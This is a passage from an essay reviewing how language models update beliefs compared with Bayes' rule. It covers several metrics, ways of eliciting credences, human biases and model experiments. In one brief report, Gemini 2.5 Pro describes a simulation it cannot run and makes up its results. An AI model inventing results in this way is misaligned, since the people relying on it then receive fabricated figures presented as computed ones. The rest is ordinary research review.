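For most evidence outside the laboratory nobody knows the likelihood ratio, so some researchers take it from the model they are testing. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, do this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In one of their examples a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers recorded how probable the model found each author's name with and without that remark, and how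 probable it found the remark after each name. For Jane Austen against William Shakespeare, this gives two quantities:

expected update = log [P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log [P(Austen | remark) / P(Shakespeare | remark)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

Imran and colleagues measured how far a remark shifts a model's log odds between two hypotheses, and compared this with the log of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives the remark under each hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule the two quantities are equal. The study's coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of a hypothesis pair, a remark and an earlier conversation. The models had up to about 15 billion parameters and had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a very small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model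 in the study, and it rose fairly steadily with size.

However, a correlation does not depend on scale, so a model whose updates were always a tenth of the right size would score a perfect 1. The observed updates in this study were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as large as the expected ones, which looks like strong conservatism. Imran and colleagues suspect this is partly because the remarks were much less probable as text than the names were. If so, the shortfall is a poor measure of how the models treat evidence.

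The coefficient also detects replacement poorly. If a model judged by the remark alone, its observed update would equal the expected update minus the prior log-odds. When priors and remarks are unrelated, subtracting the prior adds random scatter around a line that still has the correct slope. If the priors vary as much as the evidence does, the coefficient is 0.71, close to what the best models scored. Researchers could tell noise from replacement by adding the prior log-odds to the regression as a second variable. The coefficient on the prior is a − 1, which is 0 for a model that keeps its prior and −1 for one that replaces it.

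Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, use the information processing gap instead. It goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 described an updating rule as something that turns input information (the prior and the likelihood) into output information (the posterior). The gap is the difference between output and input. In the version that *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) gives, a reported posterior q over a set of hypotheses h has the gap

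Σ q(h) × log [ q(h) × P(evidence) / (P(h) × P(evidence | h)) ]

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the reported probability of h divided by its correct posterior probability. The sum is therefore the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reported and correct posterior distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) notes that the gap is never negative and that only Bayes' rule brings it to 0, though this result depends on Zellner's choice of how to measure information.

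For the contractor, the correct posterior is 67%. A model that stays at 80% has a gap of 0.04, and one that replaces its judgment and answers 33% has a gap of 0.23. A model that raises its estimate to 94.5% after reading the complaint also has a gap of 0.23. The gap measures how far an answer is from the Bayesian one but not in which direction, so the answers themselves are needed to identify the kind of error.

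As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, Chen and colleagues asked the model for its own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses and compared its posterior with their product. Of the several ways they tried of having models take in evidence, some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models supplied were wrong. For example, a model might say that a complaint is ten times as likely for an unreliable contractor, when the true figure is two, but still correctly give a 67% chance that the contractor is reliable. Its own figures imply 29%, so the gap between its posterior and those figures is large even though its answer is right. A small gap means that a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but they can still all be wrong.

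### Whether the prior predicts the change

Another test, which doesn't require a likelihood ratio, is whether the expected change in a model's estimate is zero. For a Bayesian it always is, which is called the martingale property. If the homeowner's model's estimate could be predicted to fall tomorrow, it should already be lower today. Suppose again that complaints turn up for 10% of reliable contractors and 20% of the others. If the model starts with an 80% estimate that the contractor is reliable, the chance of a complaint is 12%, and a complaint should lower the estimate to 67%. In the other 88% of cases, the absence of a complaint should raise it to 82%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 80%, the same as the starting estimate.

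He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a regression over many questions:

change in credence = constant + M × prior + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the change in a judgment against the prior, which equals the covariance of the change with the prior divided by the variance of the prior. M is 0 for a Bayesian with accurate priors. Under replacement, the new judgment r is independent of the prior p. The change is r − p, and its covariance with p is minus the variance of p, so M is −1. Under entrenchment, high estimates rise and low ones fall, so M is positive. If estimates of 80% go to 84% and estimates of 20% go to 16%, M is 8/60, or about 0.13.

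To see what the score picks up, suppose half the contractors start at 80% and half at 20%, that these priors are accurate, and that complaints arrive at the rates above. Different weights in Grether's equation then give these scores:

| Behaviour | a | b | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Underreacts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Overreacts | 1 | 3 | −0.05 |
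| Replaces | 0 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Entrenches | 1.5 | 1 | 0.29 |

With evidence this weak, the score depends almost entirely on the prior weight. It therefore detects replacement well but is nearly useless for checking whether a model gives evidence its proper weight, since a model that ignored every complaint would get a perfect score. A replacing model scores slightly above −1 here because contractors with low priors get a few more complaints, which makes the new judgment slightly related to the old one. Its score moves closer to 0 as the evidence gets stronger, and if a document settles the question beyond doubt, it gives the same answer as a Bayesian.

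He and colleagues applied the score to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for the Reddit opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a chain of reasoning. But the models received no new evidence between steps, so the result shows only that their reasoning tended to move them further towards their first impression. It does not show how they would respond to a new document.

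Noise in the measured prior pushes the score down. If a model's answer is 5 points too high by chance, the next answer will on average be 5 points lower, and the regression counts this drop as a change that the prior predicted. For a perfect Bayesian whose true priors have variance V, measured with noise of variance s, the score is −s/(V + s) instead of 0. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the score is −0.2, which looks like partial replacement. Such noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

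In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove the bias using the belief from one step earlier. They divide that earlier belief's covariance with the latest change by its covariance with the current belief, so no measurement error enters the same covariance twice. In 300 simulated runs of a rational agent, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. The correction assumes the errors at different steps are independent, which may not hold if the model has its last estimate in context and carries part of that estimate's error into the next one.

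A miscalibrated prior can raise or lower the score even if every update follows Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose a model gives each contractor in one group a 90% chance of being reliable when 70% of them are, and each contractor in another group a 10% chance when 30% are. Conclusive evidence lowers its average estimate for the first group by 20 points and raises its average for the second by 20, so the score is −0.5. If the model is instead underconfident, giving 60% where 80% would be right and 40% where 20% would be right, good evidence moves its average estimates further apart, and the score is positive even though the model is updating correctly.

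This matters in practice because *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) traced most of its models' departures from the Bayesian answer to bad priors and found their updates broadly sound. He and colleagues, however, found that forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with scores further from 0. That would be unlikely if good reasoning were correcting timid first answers, so entrenchment seems the better explanation of their result. A positive score is more ambiguous where nobody can check the answers, as with the Reddit opinions.

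The excess-movement statistic starts from the same property. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. Their statistic is

excess movement = average movement − average fall in uncertainty

Excess movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence minus the drop in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, it is 0 on average, whatever the evidence. Suppose someone will see two fair coins tossed and gives a 25% chance to two heads. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement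 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain has positive excess movement.

The statistic allows a crude test of a single conversation. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has an initial uncertainty of 0.25, so total movement can't exceed 0.25 on average, and the chance that it exceeds 5 is at most 5%. A model would have to swing between 25% and 75% more than twenty times to exceed 5, so researchers average over many conversations.

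For one update from p to p′, the excess is (2p − 1)(p − p′). This is 0 whenever p is 50%, so an even prior is as uninformative here as it was in Grether's equation. The same expression shows that excess movement and the Martingale Score are close relatives. If the priors average 50%, or the changes average 0, then over single updates

excess movement = −2 × variance of the priors × Martingale Score

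Reporting both statistics, as Akke and colleagues do for models that choose chemistry experiments, therefore provides less independent confirmation than it appears to. The same noise also inflates excess movement, adding twice the noise variance at every step.

Augenblick and Rabin show that neglecting the prior and overreacting to evidence both produce excess movement, so the sign of excess movement can't be used to distinguish replacement from overreaction.Ratings of movement and uncertainty can distinguish them if each is compared separately with that of a Bayesian who sees the same evidence. Both errors produce more movement than the Bayesian's, but neglecting the prior leaves someone less certain than the Bayesian, while overreacting leaves them more certain. However, this comparison requires the correct posterior, and these statistics were meant to work without it.

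### Obtaining a credence from a model

All these measures need the model's credence as a number, and the result can depend on how researchers obtain it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Imran and colleagues read credences from these probabilities. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does the same for multiple-choice questions, which have few enough options to give the exact distribution over answers. This avoids sampling error and detects very small changes. However, the probability of a phrase depends on its wording and length as well as on whether the model treats it as true. For example, "unreliable" and "not reliable" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. And if the model reasons before it answers, the final probability reflects only the reasoning it happened to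 write that time.

Asking for a percentage is simpler and works with any model, but models tend to give round and extreme figures. In a replication of an experiment on how people judge others, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for the probabilities behind a likelihood ratio, and 99.0% and 95.6% of the resulting ratios, respectively, were infinite. Grether's equation can't use an infinite value. Researchers can replace 100% with a slightly lower figure, but the choice of figure matters a great deal because 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9999% has log-odds of 13.8, and a few such extreme values can determine the fitted weights.

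A stated percentage may also differ from what guides the model's decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' actions revealed decision-relevant information that their stated beliefs left out. In the contractor example, a tester could ask the model how large a deposit the homeowner should pay, before and after showing it the complaint, and check whether the advice changes along with the percentage.

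Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times. If each answer is a yes or no, the share of yeses may not be a credence, since a model that gives the contractor an 80% chance of being reliable could reasonably answer "yes" every time. Even with a hundred answers, a share of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. Asking for a percentage each time and averaging the answers is usually better. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that repeated percentages vary most when their average is near the middle of the scale and least near the ends, much as people's do. With the noise in the earlier example, averaging ten answers would shrink the false Martingale Score from −0.2 to about −0.02.

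Researchers can also have a second model estimate the first model's credence from its text. When He et al. did this with GPT-4o, its ratings correlated at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human raters on small samples. This method suits long reasoning that contains no numbers, and it measures the impression a reader would get. But GPT-4o saw all the steps at once, so a conclusion near the end could have influenced its rating of the beginning.

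Researchers must also choose whether to ask for the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations or in the same one. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept at their stated probabilities but that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. When the three models they tested gave related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half the sets of probabilities were open to such bets in almost every condition. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for a Gemma 4 model.

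Some apparent updating errors may therefore be inconsistencies between separate conversations. Asking everything in one conversation creates a different problem: the model's earlier figures are in its context, so it can make the posterior fit them. It might pass the test without being able to update in ordinary use, where nobody has just asked it for a likelihood ratio. A careful study would collect the numbers both ways and report how much the results differ.

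### The same evidence in a fresh context

Researchers can test how a model's earlier answer affects its next one by presenting the same evidence in two ways. In the first, the model reads the references, gives an estimate, reads the complaint and gives a new estimate. In the second, it reads the references and the complaint together in a fresh context and gives a single estimate. Both should end at 67%. If the conversation ends at 75% and the fresh context gives 67%, something about having answered earlier has kept the estimate too high.

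The difference could come from the first estimate, the order of the documents or the extra turns. A tester can separate these by rerunning the conversation with the first estimate replaced by a neutral acknowledgement. If the answer falls to 67%, the estimate was responsible. In another version, the tester changes the first estimate from 80% to 40% and leaves the references unchanged, and an ideal reader would still answer 67%.

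A model won't give exactly the same answer in two fresh contexts, so the tester needs many runs of each kind to know how large a difference chance would produce. Repeating the question can also change the answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same question repeatedly in one conversation, and their answer probabilities drifted at first although they received no new evidence. A suitable control is a conversation in which the model gives its second estimate without seeing the complaint.

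Getting the same answer in the conversation and in a fresh context doesn't prove that the model integrates evidence. A model that judges by the last document alone would answer 33% in both. The tester also has to replace the strong references with weak ones and check that both answers change by the right amount. The fresh answer may itself be wrong, because a model may read a long file badly when it gets everything at once. The comparison measures the effect of the earlier answer, but the tester needs a known posterior or a real outcome to tell whether that effect made the judgment worse.

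Zeng and Zhang ran such a comparison on 4,580 sets of patient data. The model's risk estimates were 9.5 percentage points higher on average when it was given its preceding assessment than when it was given the current data alone, and the two estimates typically differed by about 15 points in either direction. But the evidence wasn't quite the same in both conditions, because an earlier assessment can carry information about how the patient was doing before. Their experiment with assigned estimates avoids this problem.

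### Testing a written assessment claim by claim

A written assessment has no single credence to put into these formulas, so a tester could work through it one claim at a time. The design below illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose a model's assessment of the contractor makes 40 separate claims, and the new evidence is the complaint about a three-month delay. Before seeing any revised version, two or more people mark which claims the complaint bears on and how each of those should change. They need to know the model's reasons as well as its claims, because whether a claim is relevant can depend on what supports it, as with the contractor whose punctuality the model had inferred from his licence. Say they agree on five affected claims and 35 unaffected ones. The model then reads the complaint and revises its assessment, and the tester computes two rates:

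share kept = unaffected claims that remain / all unaffected claims

share revised = affected claims that change as they should / all affected claims

| Revised assessment | Share kept | Share revised | Claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written afresh around the complaint | 14 of 35 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Old text with one sentence changed | 35 of 35 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

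The two rates have to be reported separately because the overall count in the last column can mislead. By that count, the model that changed one sentence did far better, but only because most claims needed no change. It ignored most of what the complaint implied. If a single figure is necessary, the tester can add the two rates and subtract 1. A model that changes nothing then scores 0, as does one that corrects every affected claim but discards everything unaffected. A model that alters claims at random also scores 0 on average, if its changes to affected claims are all correct. In the table, the rewritten assessment scores 0.4 and the lightly edited one scores 0.2.

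Suppose a model writes an assessment of a contractor, then revises it after reading a complaint about him. A claim may be missing from the revision because the model no longer accepts it or because the model shortened the text. The tester can find out which by asking the model about each missing claim. The tester can also have the model revise the assessment after reading something irrelevant to its claims, such as a note that the contractor has repainted his van. If the model drops a tenth of its claims in that revision, only losses beyond a tenth count as a response to the complaint. The tester needs to count new claims separately, because the model might keep every claim it should and still add one that the complaint doesn't support, such as that the contractor is short of money.

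For many claims, the correct revision is a matter of degree. "He finishes on time" might become "he usually finishes on time" or "he is often late", and the complaint may justify only the first. If the tester knows how strong the evidence is, they can ask the model for the probability of each claim before and after the complaint, then use the affected claims to estimate the two weights in Grether's equation. The probabilities of the unaffected claims should not change, because their likelihood ratio is 1. Because the 40 claims start from different probabilities, the test has variation in priors that a single verdict on the contractor would lack.

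## How large the updates of people and models are

In the classic laboratory experiments, people moved their judgments in the right direction but by much less than Bayes' rule requires. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards published the best-known of these in 1966. As Samanta and colleagues describe the task, an experimenter draws poker chips one at a time from one of two bookbags that hold different mixtures of colours. After each draw, the participant estimates which bag they come from.

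Edwards illustrated the result with two bags, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the reverse. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four red ones, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People typically put the probability between 70% and 80%. Because the prior is even, only the evidence weight in Grether's equation affects the answer, and these answers correspond to a weight between 0.25 and 0.41. People therefore needed two and a half to four chips to move as far as one chip should have moved them, which Edwards called conservatism.

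In other problems people neglect the prior, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Suppose 15% of a city's taxis are green, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel note that the correct probability that it was green is 41%. In 100 accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 green taxis and mistake 17 others for green, so 12 of the 29 taxis reported as green, or 41%, would be green. The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the share of green taxis. This answer gives the prior a weight of 0 and the evidence a weight of 1, so the evidence completely replaces the prior.

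The two findings are compatible. The bookbag problem starts from an even prior, so it can't show whether people neglect priors. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* describes evidence that people underweight the prior, the likelihood or both. People tend to be conservative on abstract problems about urns and to neglect the prior on problems told as stories, such as the one about the taxi.

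When evidence keeps arriving, a low prior weight causes overreaction at first and underreaction later. Suppose that with each new complaint, someone halves their previous log-odds and then gives the complaint its full weight. They start 80% confident in the contractor, and every complaint has a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

| Complaints so far | Bayes' rule | Half of the prior kept each time |
|---|---|---|
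| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 20% |

The second person's estimate can never fall below 20%, however many complaints they read, because at that point each new complaint only makes up for the weight the old ones lose. One letter of praise with a ratio of 2 would then bring their estimate back to 50%. The same letter would raise the Bayesian's estimate from 0.4% to 0.8%.

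### Weak and strong evidence

A person's evidence weight varies with the evidence. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky separated the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, and the question is whether that side is heads. Three heads in three spins make heads 77% likely to be the favoured side. Nineteen heads in 33 spins make it 88% likely, because heads then lead tails by five instead of three. People tend to be more confident after the three straight heads, because they respond to the proportion of heads and make too little allowance for the number of spins.

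Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They tested this in abstract and naturalistic experiments and in sports betting markets. Their explanation is that people know which way to move but are unsure how far, so they treat signals of different strengths too much alike. In their experimental data, Augenblick and colleagues estimated two parameters, 0.88 and 0.76, which fit the relation

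perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Here strength is the size of the log likelihood ratio. Dividing perceived strength by true strength gives the evidence weight. For someone who starts from even odds, the estimates imply these answers:

| How often the signal is right (also the correct answer) | Predicted answer | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
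| 80% | 76% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.61 |

The complaint about the contractor, with a ratio of 1/2, is close to the crossing point, so the average person in these experiments would have weighed it almost correctly. The same person would have treated a court ruling with a ratio of 1/100 as if its ratio were about 1/17. Starting from 80%, they would then give the contractor a 19% chance of being reliable, when the correct figure is 4%.

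Edwards's example shows more conservatism than this relation predicts. For twelve chips with combined odds of 30 to 1, the relation predicts a weight of about 0.66, but typical answers imply at most 0.41. Part of the difference may come from having to combine many draws, since Augenblick and colleagues also found that people undervalue several strong signals together. When participants could buy information, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Participants who scored lower on a test of whether people check their first intuition overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers a related explanation, in which people start from how informative such signals usually are and adjust too little for the features of the particular signal.

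How much people update also depends on the question they are asked. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, contrast experiments on inference, where underreaction is more common, with surveys of economic forecasts, where overreaction is. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, asked both kinds of question in the same setting, which ruled out differences in people or their information as the explanation. Their participants underreacted when they inferred a hidden state and overreacted when they forecast the next outcome.

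Edwards's bags show why the second task is harder. After the twelve chips, the bag is 97% likely to be the mostly red one, but the next chip is only 69% likely to be red, because even the mostly red bag is 30% blue. A good forecaster has to change their credence about the bag a lot and their credence about the next chip much less.

Averages also hide differences between people. In Gonzalez-Fernandez's experiment, the most common bias among individuals was the hot-hand fallacy (inferring too much from a streak), yet it largely disappeared from the group average. An average evidence weight near 1 may therefore describe hardly anyone in the sample. Averages over language models, or over many prompts to one model, can hide differences in the same way.

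### Coins, films and patients

Early language models gave the prior too much weight. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on experiments from psychology. In one experiment, a wheel of fortune showed how likely each of two urns was, a ball was drawn from one of them, and the model had to estimate which urn it came from. The seven best-known models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all put much more weight on the wheel than on the ball. They still scored well for accuracy, so the unequal weights weren't visible from the accuracy score. Asking five models to reason step by step improved their accuracy by about 9% on average. People given the same task tend to underweight both the wheel and the ball, so the models weren't simply copying a human error.

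Samanta and colleagues adapted the bookbag task in BayesBench, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For the coin experiment, they told each model that it was predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias and that it must answer A for heads or B for tails. They sent each flip as a separate message and filled in "Noted." as the model's reply. They then gave the totals so far and asked for a prediction of the next flip. They took the prediction from the probability the model assigned to each letter, then repeated the question with the letters swapped and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a letter. They did this over 100 flips for coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time.

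An ideal observer who has seen 75 heads in 100 flips gives the next flip a 75% chance of heads. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 100%. The totals were in the prompt, so losing count can't explain these errors.

The overreaction of the larger models is harder to interpret. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best guess for any one toss is heads. A model trained to give the best answer might therefore put nearly all its probability on A, even if it would answer "75%" when asked for a percentage. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the way they ask can affect the result, and connect the extreme answers to earlier findings that the later stages of training make models overconfident.

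How the flips were presented affected the smaller models too. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, about 15 with five or ten, and 18 with all hundred in a single message. Some of the apparent weakness in the response to evidence therefore comes from presenting the evidence in very small pieces.

BayesBench also separates inferring something hidden from using it to make a prediction. Samanta and colleagues sorted film viewers into four types by taste and gave each model each type's average ratings of 50 films, with the titles and genres disguised. The model then saw a new viewer's ratings one by one. It had to say which type the viewer belonged to and how they would rate another film. The researchers scored both answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.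 Here, 0 is a perfect match with the Bayesian reference and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

Within each family, the largest model was better than the smallest at inferring the type and worse at predicting the rating. Telling models which type they had judged most likely helped some of them, but only modestly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reference used the full spread of each type's ratings and the models saw only averages. Overconfidence could produce much of the gap. If a viewer's most likely rating is four stars, with a 40% chance, a model that is certain of four stars still has a distance of 60. The result resembles what Fan and colleagues found in people, because in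 both the size of the error depends on whether the question is about the hidden state or the next outcome.

Something similar happened when the models judged how urgently a simulated patient needed care. The larger models became better at recognising whether a patient was exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but they didn't reliably use this to judge urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models moved 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases up to "emergency". The larger models moved cases that needed only observation down to "routine".

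In another of the experiments, models judged who was at fault in 100 disputes from a Reddit forum. They were more lenient towards the person who posted the dispute when they discussed it with a simulation of that person than when they only read the facts. The bias was strongest early, when most of the evidence was background, and larger models became less biased as more relevant facts arrived.

### Poker hands and news

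A model can make large updates that are almost unrelated to the evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain recorded 1,084 beliefs that Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, formed about an opponent's cards in two-player poker. They compared these beliefs with a Bayesian calculation that accounted for the opponent's actions. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06.

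A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If the spread of the updates was inflated by the same factor of three to six, the evidence weight is 0.18 to 0.36. Someone who looked only at the size of the changes would conclude that the model overreacted, while a regression would suggest conservatism. Neither describes the model well. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that it moved by a nearly fixed amount whatever the opponent did.

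The model also gave weak "trash" hands a 17% chance when the Bayesian calculation gave 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect. In the taxi problem, however, people are told the base rate and ignore it. A poker player could make the model's mistake either by ignoring how common weak hands are or by never having worked it out, and only in the second case would they need a better prior.

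*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports better updating early in other games, when beliefs measured inside the models followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the models' stated beliefs did. The updates moved away from Bayes' rule as the games went on.

News gives a more natural test, but the correct update is unknown. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) matched 203 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with news items to make 1,613 pairs. A model answered each question as of the day the question opened, then again as of a later date with a news snippet added. The researchers compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the site's combined human forecast. They tested six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained in step-by-step reasoning.

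Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models tended to update too little. When the models rated their confidence before and after seeing the news, the change matched the change in the human forecast (up, down or none) in only 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would match in 33%. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model reached 49%. The models could therefore get some information from the news that they didn't use when rating their confidence. Also giving them all the earlier news didn't help consistently, and the two larger reasoning models got worse.

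It is less clear whether these updates were too small in the Bayesian sense. The benchmark is how much human forecasters updated, and people underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence. The human updates also reflected everything forecasters had learned since the question opened, whereas the model in the main test saw one snippet. If the snippet contained only part of that information, a smaller update would be correct. Using longer news histories partly addresses this problem, but they included only what the search had found.

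The scales also differ. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a change of three or four percentage points. The researchers rescaled the human forecasts with a formula that turns full confidence in the correct outcome into 73%. Because of these choices, readers can't calculate an evidence weight from the published figures. The study is better evidence that small models respond inconsistently to news than it is of how large their updates are relative to the right amount.

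### When the probabilities are in the prompt

Reasoning makes a very large difference when the model has all the numbers it needs. In the invented protein problems of Filbry and colleagues, each protein has hidden attributes, and the model gets the exact distribution of each attribute for each protein. A measurement then reveals something about the attributes. In one example, four proteins had equal priors and the measurement was −1.47. By Bayes' rule, the first protein was then 96.7% likely and the third 3.3%, and the other two had probabilities near zero.

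Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model released in 2026, gave the first protein 64.3% and the third 35.7%. It ranked them correctly and ruled out the other two. But the measurement favoured the first over the third by 29 to 1, and the model's answer implies odds of less than 2 to 1. This is an evidence weight of 0.17, lower than the weights in Edwards's example. With reasoning, the same model wrote out the formula, calculated the likelihood for each protein, and reached 96.7% and 3.3%.

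Filbry and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in the full experiment. They ran 40 problems with eight proteins each, in which the model chose up to six measurements and updated its probabilities after each one. They also ran 40 games of Twenty Questions, in which the model tried to identify an animal. They compared the model with an ideal Bayesian that chose its own measurements or questions. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal Bayesian did. A poor update makes the model's probabilities less accurate and can also lead it to choose a less useful measurement or question next.

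Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, their probabilities in the protein problems were close to exact however many measurements they had, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian throughout. The remaining mistakes came from arithmetic errors or from the model reaching its token limit before it finished. The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of computation for an agent that updates after every step.

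Twenty Questions had no outside standard for the probabilities, so Filbry and colleagues tested whether each model's conclusions matched its own judgments about individual animals and questions. Reasoning made the models more consistent here too. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Filbry and colleagues then made the protein problems too complicated for any exact formula. The attributes depended on one another, and each measurement depended on several of them, so the likelihood was an average over every combination of hidden values. They gave these problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. One example had these results:

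| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning alone, the model correctly set out to estimate the likelihoods by random simulation, but it had no way to run one, so it described the simulation and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used the average value of each attribute and ignored the variation around it, which led it to rule out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. Later evidence could not correct this error, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. Once the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. Across all the hard problems,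 its performance with code was close to the ideal.

Engineers have built systems on the assumption that models can't do this. In Twenty Questions, one such system, BED-LLM, uses the model only to estimate how likely a given answer is for a given animal, and calculates everything else outside the model. When Filbry and colleagues simply told current reasoning models to do the whole procedure themselves, the models did about as well as BED-LLM, and sometimes better.

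### What stated probabilities leave out

These results show that recent models can apply Bayes' rule to stated probabilities when they can reason before answering, so failing without reasoning doesn't mean they lack the ability.

The protein problems leave out much of what makes the contractor's complaint difficult. The homeowner's model isn't told how often unreliable contractors attract such complaints, so it has to estimate that from the complaint's wording. It also has to consider whether a competitor might have written the complaint and whether the complaint repeats something already in the references. Filbry and colleagues asked for a posterior directly, whereas the homeowner's model has to recognise that it should update at all.

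The experiment also didn't require the model to revise an earlier judgment. For each new estimate in the protein problems, the researchers supplied the original prior and all the results so far, so a model could recalculate from the beginning. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether it would give its own previous estimate the right weight if that estimate were in the conversation.

The gap between the near-perfect protein results and the poor Metaculus forecasts may be due to model size rather than to evidence written in ordinary prose. The forecasting models had at most 8 billion parameters, while the best protein results came from models several times larger. To isolate the effect of prose, a tester would have to give the same strong model the same evidence twice, once with its likelihoods and once as plain text.

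The contradictions that Filbry and colleagues found between separate conversations can look like updates. They checked forecasts against three requirements: that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, that a narrower event is never likelier than a broader one that includes it, and that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

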